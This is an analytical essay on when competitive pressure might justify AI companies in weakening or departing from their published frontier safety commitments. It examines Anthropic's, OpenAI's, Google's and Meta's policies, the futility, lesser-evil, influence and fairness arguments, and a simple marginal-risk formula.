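# When competitive pressure justifies an AI lab in departing from its stated commitments

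## What AI labs have promised, and why they say they must revise it

Since 2023, about a dozen of the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published promises about when they will hold a model back. Several have since weakened their promises or added exceptions. They cite competition, among other reasons, arguing that if a careful company stops, a less careful one will go ahead and the public will be no safer. Whether that is a good reason depends partly on facts about the industry and partly on older ethical questions about promises and about taking part in a wrong that others would commit anyway.

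### Frontier labs and safety frameworks

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. People in the field say "lab" out of habit, but most of these companies are businesses with paying customers. The group has no fixed membership. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), which companies signed that year, defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced existing models. A company that stops improving its models therefore leaves the group once enough others advance, which helps explain why these companies fear delay so much.

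A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which safeguards its models must have, depending on what they can do. Its rules are usually conditional. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must put certain protections in place before it goes further. Anthropic (2026) described these if-then commitments, when announcing the third version of its policy, as a way to deal with risks that did not yet exist when it wrote the first version but could appear quickly. Most frameworks focus on a few severe dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the common ones as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

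The clearest example of a rule concerns biological weapons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, collects the wording of twelve companies' policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the level called High if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help counts only if it goes beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Under the policy, OpenAI will not release a model at that level until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

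Anthropic has a similar threshold and names the safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must keep up at least the following protections against such weapons:

- classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous exchanges;
- access controls, so that only trusted users get exemptions from the classifiers;
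- continual attempts to break the protections, both by testers and by outsiders who earn a reward for finding a way through;
- security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's other safeguards.

Anthropic switched these protections on in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold. Although its tests were inconclusive, the company applied the stricter safeguards, so the rule did affect a real release.

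More demanding clauses apply when the safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. These clauses place little burden on a company until they apply, but following them then may mean falling behind the leading labs.

### From one policy to a dozen

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy it, in what it calls a race to the top. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but rivals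 did follow Anthropic, which says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

Governments took up the idea next. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to specify in it which risks it would consider intolerable. In the extreme case, if no safeguard could keep a model's risks below the intolerable level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

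The Seoul text contains no exception for competition, so the signatories' pledge to hold back does not depend on their rivals doing the same. But it allows their approaches to evolve and calls for them to publish their reasons when that happens. A company that revises its framework and explains why can therefore say that it has followed the procedure agreed in Seoul, even if the revision removes what made the original pledge valuable.

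As of December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a framework. Williams and colleagues had counted thirteen organisations two months earlier because they included Shanghai AI Lab. All of these documents began as voluntary policies. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but the developer still chooses much of its content. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If it departs from that policy, it mainly risks losing other people's trust.

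### Three kinds of departure

A commitment is a company's public statement of what it will or will not do, on which others may rely. A departure is any move away from a commitment, whether the company rewrites it openly, uses an exception written into it, or breaks it.

Openly rewriting a commitment is the most common kind of departure on record, at least partly because companies announce it. Anthropic's policy page (2026), last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 as the current version, the ninth since September 2023. Some of these versions did little more than clarify a definition, but the February 2026 version dropped the company's earlier commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

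A company uses a built-in exception when its policy already allows it to do less under some condition and that condition is met. The most important exceptions here are competitor clauses, which make a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk measured against competitors' models. A company that relies on such a clause technically complies with its policy, but it may still surprise people who trusted its main promise. Anthropic's old policy put its exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many readers seem to have taken the promise to pause as binding anyway, and that the company failed to correct them.

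A lab breaches its policy when it fails to do what the version in force requires. Most documented breaches are small. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several lapses, according to its published policy history (Anthropic, 2026). For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some standard techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal and did not blame competitors. In the next version of the policy, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, so in this case a breach led directly to a revision.

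Six of the original sixteen Seoul signatories may have committed a larger breach by failing to keep the simplest promise in the text, which was to publish a framework. Months after the deadline, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai appear neither in METR's list nor in that of Williams and colleagues. Some of them may have published a document that neither group counted.

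Some of these departures are easier for outsiders to detect than others. Anyone can spot a revision by comparing two versions of a policy, but the use of an exception becomes visible only if the company announces it. A breach can stay hidden, especially where the commitment is loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies, found commitments so vague that readers often could not determine whether a company had kept them; the median score was about 18 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks at five leading companies in July 2026, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

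Being open about a departure does not show that it is justified, however. If a company publicly rewrites a rule a week before the rule would have stopped a release, the release goes ahead just as it would if the company had broken the rule.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Companies revise their frameworks for many reasons, some unrelated to rivals, such as when tests are less conclusive than expected or a definition proves ambiguous. Revising because of competition is different because it changes what the company is trying to measure.

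Absolute risk is all the risk that a company's models pose, whatever other companies do. Marginal risk is the risk those models add to what other companies' models would pose anyway. Suppose criminals would carry out 40 serious cyberattacks in a year using models already on the market. Another company then releases a model without safeguards, and criminals use it in 30 attacks. In 25 of those attacks, they would otherwise have used a rival's model and done the same damage. In the other five, they would have given up. The total rises from 40 to 45, so the company's absolute risk is 30 attacks a year and its marginal risk is five.

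Now suppose the company had promised never to release a model that enabled more than ten attacks a year. Whether it has kept that promise depends on how it measures risk, because the same model, used by the same criminals, is at three times the limit in absolute risk but well under it in marginal risk.

The argument depends on the number 25, which nobody can observe directly because it describes what would have happened if the company had held back. To estimate it, the company has to judge how capable its rivals' models are and how good their safeguards are, but rivals may not share the information it needs.

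Marginal risk can be measured against any baseline, such as the world before modern AI or a company's own previous model. Williams and colleagues think the general approach is sensible, partly because absolute risk is so hard to quantify, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. A baseline set by competitors can also rise with each new release. In the example, the next company to release a model starts from 45 attacks instead of 40. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model can therefore look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

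### The collective action problem

The usual reason given for a company to measure itself against its rivals is that it faces a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. For example, a shrinking fish stock would recover if every boat stayed in port for a season, but a boat that stays in port alone loses its catch, and the other boats take most of the fish it spared.

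A frontier lab that delays a model in order to finish its safeguards bears the cost of the delay itself, in customers and revenue and perhaps in staff. The public gains much less if a rival releases a comparable model in the meantime. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had defended the 2026 rewrite in these terms, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei extends the point to governments. He calls a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. (He does favour slowing down, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.)

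Anthropic's policy goes further, arguing that holding back alone could do harm as well as achieve little. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the company writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". On this view, careful companies could no longer study how to make advanced models safe. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet, but it considers the situation likely and is preparing for it.

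This is the replacement argument, in which someone justifies an otherwise objectionable act by saying "if we don't, others will". It can't always be a good reason, because every company in a race could give it at the same time. But it is hard to rule out entirely, since a pause might leave people worse off if it gave a reckless rival the lead. When does it justify a lab in departing from what it promised?

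## The argument "if we don't, others will", premise by premise

The slogan can stand for at least four arguments. A company may mean that holding back would change nothing (futility), that it would do less damage than whoever took its place (lesser evil), that it can do good only from the frontier (influence), or that nobody should have to bear the burden of everyone's safety alone (fairness). These arguments rest on different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

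Speakers seldom keep them apart, and their motives are also mixed. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger listed the thought that somebody else will do it among the companies' motives, next to "the desire to make tons of money". An argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it, but the profit is a reason to check every step.

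### Futility

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as the news site Futurism reported. Spelled out, the argument might run:

1. If the company holds back, rivals will go ahead with similar models.
2. Those models will cause the same harm, about as soon, as the company's own would have.
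3. Holding back would have no other good effect, for instance on what rivals or governments do.
4. So holding back would prevent nothing.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Rivals would plausibly go ahead, but it is much harder to show that they would cause all of the same harm just as soon. A rival's model that arrives six months later, or is a little weaker, causes only part of that harm. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow development without regulators' help. They may well be right about the pace of the whole industry, but a company that withholds one dangerous model could still spare some of the people it would have harmed.

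People who make this argument tend to leave out premise 3, although the argument fails without it. Even if all the premises are true, they show only that going ahead does no harm. That removes an objection to departing from a commitment, but to have a reason to depart from it, the company has to point to some good it does by going ahead.

### Lesser evil

One candidate is that the company would do the dangerous thing more safely than anyone else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The argument behind the second half of that sentence is roughly this:

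1. Somebody will build this kind of model whatever the company does.
2. The company would build it more safely than the others would.
3. The company's model would take the place of a more dangerous one, instead of being added to it.
4. So the world is safer if the company goes ahead.

Critics usually attack premise 2. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares a bluntly nationalist case for racing ahead with a much more careful one by the writer Scott Alexander, and concludes that they amount to the same plan: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should get there first. Any competitor can claim to be the good guys, and they can't all be right. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the premise, but it doesn't refute it, because some companies have fuller safety frameworks than others and one of them may be the most careful.

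I would not expect the dispute to end there, some reader might say, and indeed premise 3 matters more.

Suppose a careless rival's model leads to 100 units of harm a year, and a careful company's model would lead to 60 with the same users. If the careful company wins over all of those users, it prevents 40 units of harm. If it wins over half, the total is 80 units, 50 from the rival's model and 30 from its own, so it prevents 20. But if it attracts an equal number of new users while the rival keeps its own, the total rises to 160. Since AI companies sell their models side by side, one is unlikely to replace another completely in ordinary competition.

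It is more plausible if the first company to build a very powerful system can decide what happens next. Alexander (2026) has this situation in mind in *Against SURA*, which opposes a policy he calls "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). He would prefer a worldwide pause. If that fails, he wants the safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as possible, agree among themselves to pause for as long as their joint lead lasts, and spend that time making their systems safe. They would release the systems just before less careful rivals caught up.

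Alexander and his critics have argued about this largely through comparisons. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says that he votes for the less bad of two parties and would not ask Ukraine to surrender alone. Pace answers with a story in which Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. Ukraine is resisting a danger that others created, whereas the citizens' militia is a second danger of the same kind. Which comparison fits an AI company depends largely on whether its model displaces a worse one.

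### Influence

Amodei doesn't rest his case on getting there first. In his November essay, Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He argues that a careful company at the frontier changes how the others behave. The worry about losing the "ability to do safety research", which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises, belongs to the same argument. Put together:

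1. A company needs frontier models to do the most useful safety research and to shape industry practice and law.
2. If the company held back in this case, it would lose that position.
3. The company will use its position to reduce risk.
4. It will avert more harm in this way than it causes by staying in the race.
5. So it should go ahead.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which compares two quantities that are very hard to measure. Amodei acknowledges the difficulty, writing that a leading company can pull the others upward harder, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, though he admits to many mistakes.

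Premise 2 is weaker than it looks because influence comes in degrees. Amodei himself says that a company that isn't in the lead can still set an example, though less powerfully. A lab that slips from first place to second therefore loses only some of its influence.

Premise 3 also has a problem, because Alexander's plan works only if the leading companies stop when the time comes and spend their lead on safety. He lists ensuring this among the plan's requirements. Outsiders have to take that restraint on trust, and a company that has just withdrawn a promise to stop has given them less reason to trust it. However, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safeguards could keep up. This is at least some evidence that the company will give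 up sales for safety.

The influence argument is also hard to reconcile with the futility argument. It would be strange for rivals to copy a company when it adds a safeguard but take no notice at all when it stopped. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, since rivals may copy practices that demand little and ignore those that demand a lot. Still, a company that claims great influence over its rivals can't also assume its own restraint has no effect on them.

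### Fairness

The remark about competitors "blazing ahead", which was also Kaplan's, can be read as a complaint about fairness. Anthropic likewise writes of its recommendations for the whole industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but says it aims to keep to them where it can be confident that the relevant rivals do the same. The reasoning would be:

1. Keeping the commitment costs the company customers, revenue or staff.
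2. Its rivals refuse to accept the same cost.
3. Nobody has to bear alone a cost that others refuse to share.
4. So the company may give up the commitment until its rivals accept it too.

Premise 3, the decisive step, is a moral claim, and it is reasonable in many settings. Few people would expect one farmer to pay for a flood wall that protects a whole valley when the neighbours refuse to contribute. If the valley floods, the harm falls on the neighbours who refused. But when an AI company drops a safeguard because its rivals have none, much of the added risk falls on people who never refused to do their share.

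Even where the complaint is justified, it supports coordination rather than departing from commitments. Freese (2026), in *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, points out that "somebody else will do it" is close to a textbook reason for common rules, because they protect responsible firms from being undercut. Amodei similarly argues that coordinated slowing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". According to *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Krueger proposes a sequence in which nobody would have to stop alone: company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, the United States and China then do so, and an international pause follows.

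Premise 2 can also go out of date. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow down. Their responses did not commit either company to anything, but a company that says its rivals refuse to share the burden should at least have asked them.

### The arithmetic

A simple formula relates futility to influence. Let H be the harm a departure would cause if only the company acted. The substitution rate, s, is the share of H that others would cause if the company held back. E is the extra harm the departure causes by hastening the race and weakening norms, and B is the harm the company averts because the departure lets it keep its influence.

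If the company holds back, others cause harm of sH. If it goes ahead, the total is H + E − B. Subtracting one from the other gives the net harm of departing:

net harm = (1 − s)H + E − B

On consequences alone, the company is justified in departing only if this number is below zero. (Many ethicists would object to counting only consequences.)

The first term, (1 − s)H, is the marginal risk. In the earlier cyberattack example, s is 25/30, so the marginal risk is five attacks. A company that measures only its marginal risk leaves out E, so its departure can look safer than it is.

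If H = 100, s = 0.9 and E = 15, others would cause 90 units of harm anyway, so the company adds 10, plus another 15 through its effect on the race. The departure is justified only if B is above 25. The table shows how this changes with the substitution rate.

| Substitution rate s | Harm others would not have caused, (1 − s)H | Extra harm E | B must be above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50 | 15 | 65 |
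| 0.9 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

In the last row, rivals would replace all of the harm, but the company still needs B above 15 because no one else's conduct cancels the harm the company does by speeding up the race. Departing would be harmless only if E were also zero, and even then the company would have to show some B for departing to do any net good.

The lesser-evil argument has no term of its own. Since s can't exceed 1, the simplest way to include the argument is to add to B the extra harm a worse rival would have done, to the extent that the company displaces that rival. Fairness doesn't appear. The company's lost revenue is not a harm to the public, except where it reduces the company's influence, and B already covers that.

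The formula also leaves out the benefits of AI that Amodei stresses, such as cures for diseases. A company may count them, but it has to apply the same reasoning to them. If rivals would supply 90 per cent of the harm, they would presumably supply much of the benefit too. The company could then claim about 20 of a benefit worth 200, and none of it at s = 1.

None of these quantities has a reliable measurement. B should worry readers most, because the company is predicting its own future good deeds.

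Small mistakes can reverse the answer. If the company puts B at 40 when it is really 20, it will expect its departure to reduce harm by 15 units, but the departure will add 5. The company also has an incentive to estimate B high. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei published his proposal.

### Staying in business and dropping a safeguard

The formula gives different answers for different decisions, and a company can go wrong by using the value of its whole existence to decide about one safeguard. Suppose the figures above describe dropping one safeguard before a release, so B must be above 25. Suppose too that the company's influence is worth 60, and that it would lose all of it by closing down. The company would be wrong to drop the safeguard on the grounds that 60 is more than 25, because 60 is what it would lose by closing down,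 not by keeping the safeguard.

But the company can keep the safeguard without closing down. If that means releasing the model two months late, the company might lose 5 of its 60 units of influence. Dropping the safeguard saves only those 5, so B is 5 and the net harm is 10 + 15 − 5 = 20. The company therefore has a good argument for staying in business, but that argument doesn't justify dropping the safeguard.

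Safeguards vary greatly in how much they burden a company. Anthropic says it put its protections against biological and chemical weapons in place on its own, at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", so it could hardly argue that competition forced it to choose between those protections and its survival. At the other extreme, it cites a report by the research institute RAND, according to which security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had promised that level of security before training its next model might have to stop indefinitely to keep its promise, which would put much more of its influence at stake.

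Between these extremes, a company can lose some ground and still keep its position. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If so, Anthropic kept its position despite those losses.

Even a departure with a net harm below zero may be unjustified, because the formula compares it only with holding back completely. If B is 30 in the original example, departing gives 10 + 15 − 30 = −5, which is better than holding back. But suppose the company could release the model only to vetted customers, with H = 20, E = 5 and B = 20. The result is 2 + 5 − 20 = −13. The company keeps less influence with the limited release, but does so much less harm that it is the better choice. The company must rule out such less harmful alternatives before it can say that competition justified the departure.

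*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a plan for a unilateral pause in training. A company announces that it has stopped research on making its models more capable, and defines the pause to suit its own teams. It moves staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training. Irving thinks Alexander's case against stopping alone fails against a plan like this, because Alexander mainly attacks pauses that have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

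A company could also promise to pause if its rivals do, which seems to demand still less of it. Irving doubts that such a promise is always easier to obtain than a plain pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how others will respond, and companies rarely do that. A lab with a short lead might also lose it during a trial pause, before anyone had decided whether to follow.

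Less drastic options won't always work, so it matters who has to show that they wouldn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants Alexander that a worldwide pause will probably not happen and that people should prepare for that. He doubts that this settles what any particular group should do, and he says that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". By that standard, a lab that drops a safeguard under competitive pressure has to explain why the drawbacks of a delay, a narrower release or a conditional promise would have been too great.

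## What the policies themselves say about competitors

Some AI companies have stated in advance how a rival's conduct would change their own duties. A company that later relies on such a clause can fairly say that it gave notice. Much then depends on the wording: how careless the rival has to be, who judges that, and how far the company may lower its own safeguards in response.

### Anthropic's exceptions of 2023 and 2024

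Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, required the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but made an exception for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe would probably follow soon unless someone stopped it, in a situation where AI would be useful for stopping it. A commercial rival with mediocre safeguards falls far short of this description. In such an emergency, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would publish its reasons as far as possible.

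A footnote in the October 2024 version contained a much broader exception. It applied if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower the safeguards it required of itself, on the ground that this would add little risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

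The two exceptions rest on different arguments. The 2023 exception allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules to help stop somebody worse, which is a version of the lesser-evil argument. The 2024 exception required only that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk be small, which is the futility argument. It also dropped the promise to consult governments beforehand.

The headline promise stayed as firm as ever, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with it.

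### Appendix A

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reversed this structure. For each capability level, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Appendix A, on competitors, sets out when Anthropic also binds itself to something like the industry recommendations. The wording below is from the current version, 3.4 (July 2026).

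The gap between the two lists is especially wide for AI that could automate AI research. For such systems, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, fund ambitious security research, and assess its models' alignment systematically. It also wants its own testers to become better at breaking its safeguards than the outsiders who earn rewards for doing so. Under the industry list, a developer should instead be able to argue strongly that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves, and that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not get significant help from them in causing one. A company could complete everything on the first list and still be unable to make that argument, which would probably require controls that restrict even the chief executive.

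Appendix A has three scenarios:

- Anthropic in the lead. Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It delays development and deployment as needed until it has one, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence about all the competitors who have a highly capable model or will soon have one: each can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does.
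- General upleveling. Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a safeguard significantly better than its own, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to match it, but it need not delay anything.

When Anthropic is in the lead, its duty to delay lasts no longer than the lead. Suppose the safety work needs ten months and the nearest rival is six months behind. Anthropic would have to wait at most about six months, and less if it stopped considering its shrinking lead significant. It could then proceed with the safety work unfinished. This resembles Alexander's plan for the careful companies' joint lead.

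If a rival is one month behind and has poor safeguards, neither duty to delay applies. Anthropic can't show that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and it can't show that all the competitors who will have one are safe. People usually say "if we don't, others will" in this situation, so Appendix A leaves Anthropic free to go ahead when the pressure to do so is greatest.

Even one secretive competitor with excellent safeguards would have the same effect as a careless one, because Anthropic would lack evidence of those safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it often will not know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It hopes commitments like these can help avoid an accidental race to the bottom if other developers also invest in showing that they are careful.

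Since April 2026, the policy has also stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and the company writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so to improve safety. This has some value as a declaration of intent, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

### When is a model "highly capable"?

Both duties to delay depend on the term "highly capable". Anthropic applies it to a model if it concludes that the model crosses its threshold for automated AI research. It can conclude this if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of research.

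"Dramatically" here means double the rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two such years of progress would fit into one, for a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

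Any revision of this definition changes when Appendix A applies, although the appendix's own scenarios are unchanged. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady pace may well stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This is probably a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means AI could already be doing a large part of the research without either duty to delay applying.

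Whether a model has crossed a threshold can be a very close call. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR used figures in Anthropic's private version of the report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

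On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic may therefore not have a highly capable model yet, but if it is about to build one, it already meets one part of the "in the lead" scenario. The other part depends on its evidence about rivals. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, and it was still "evaluating the implications". Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the company had a duty to delay.

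### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) keeps the strict default that a model with High capability must have adequate safeguards before release, but adds an exception. The safeguards must protect against severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the next level, Critical, needs them during development as well.

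The exception applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust its own requirements, on four conditions that it summarises in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025):

1. It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
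3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 footnote because OpenAI must confirm that something has already happened, whereas a rival could trigger the footnote by being about to cross a threshold. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards only in the area concerned, so a rival's weak protections against biological weapons would not justify weaker protections against cyberattacks.

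The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is less reassuring. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 20. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 30 and still be more protective. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, which depends on how accurately OpenAI estimates the share of people it turns away who would get the same help from the rival. If nearly all of them would, a fall from 95 to 30 might add little harm, and OpenAI could conclude that the condition was met. If half of them would have given up, the same fall would be very dangerous.

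The wording covers "the overall risk of severe harm", which is broad enough to include the harm a departure causes by speeding up the race. But in this clause OpenAI promises to share evidence only for the claim that it remains more protective, and does not promise to publish its assessment of the overall risk.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment under the clause. The clause requires public acknowledgement, so a secret adjustment would be a breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, says that OpenAI has, as a precaution, treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

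Rivals' conduct can also affect a release less conspicuously. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. The group could find a model's safeguards sufficient partly because a rival's model already poses the same danger, without calling this an adjustment. The passage does not mention the four conditions, though one can argue that they govern any lowering of standards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, so a careful reader might notice if a rival's model had influenced the decision.

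The companion document's rules for accepting risk contain no exception for competitors. If the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk. Using the exception in the Preparedness Framework would not by itself release OpenAI from this rule, although the company has considerable freedom to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

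### The Charter's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety. A typical trigger for the commitment would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

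This is the replacement argument in reverse. If somebody careful will build the technology anyway, OpenAI's effort adds little except speed, and its staff would do more good by helping them. The fact that others will go ahead is a reason for a company to race only if those others are worse than it is.

The Charter's weakness is that OpenAI decides which projects qualify for its help. A company rarely concludes that its closest competitor shares its values and is careful enough to deserve help. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and has no procedure for a rival, or anyone else, to claim that the time to help has come.

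### Google and Meta

Google dropped a promise that had no clause about competitors. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme, the company published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the revised principles by citing a global competition for AI leadership in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, and said they believed democracies should lead.

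Google's argument that democracies should stay ahead in AI is the lesser-evil argument applied to countries. Google doesn't identify a rival whose weapons would be worse, or explain why it had to work on weapons for democracies to stay ahead when other companies were already selling AI to democratic armed forces. It replaced its list of prohibited uses with a general test of whether benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks, and promised human oversight and respect for international law. Under that test, Google can take its competitors' conduct into account without announcing an exception.

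In the same month, Google DeepMind updated its safety framework. It said that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic followed much the same idea a year later when it separated its company plans from its industry recommendations, but it said far more about what happens in each case.

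In defining danger, Meta's framework of February 2025 asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, a model can't do that if a rival's model already can, so it would never reach the threshold and Meta would not need to invoke an exception. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for choosing which dangers to track, but OpenAI compares frontier AI with the tools available without it, such as those of 2021, so a rival's new release can't change that baseline.

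### Triggers, decisions, disclosure and floors

The passages from Google DeepMind and Meta are too general for a detailed comparison. The table sets the more specific clauses side by side.

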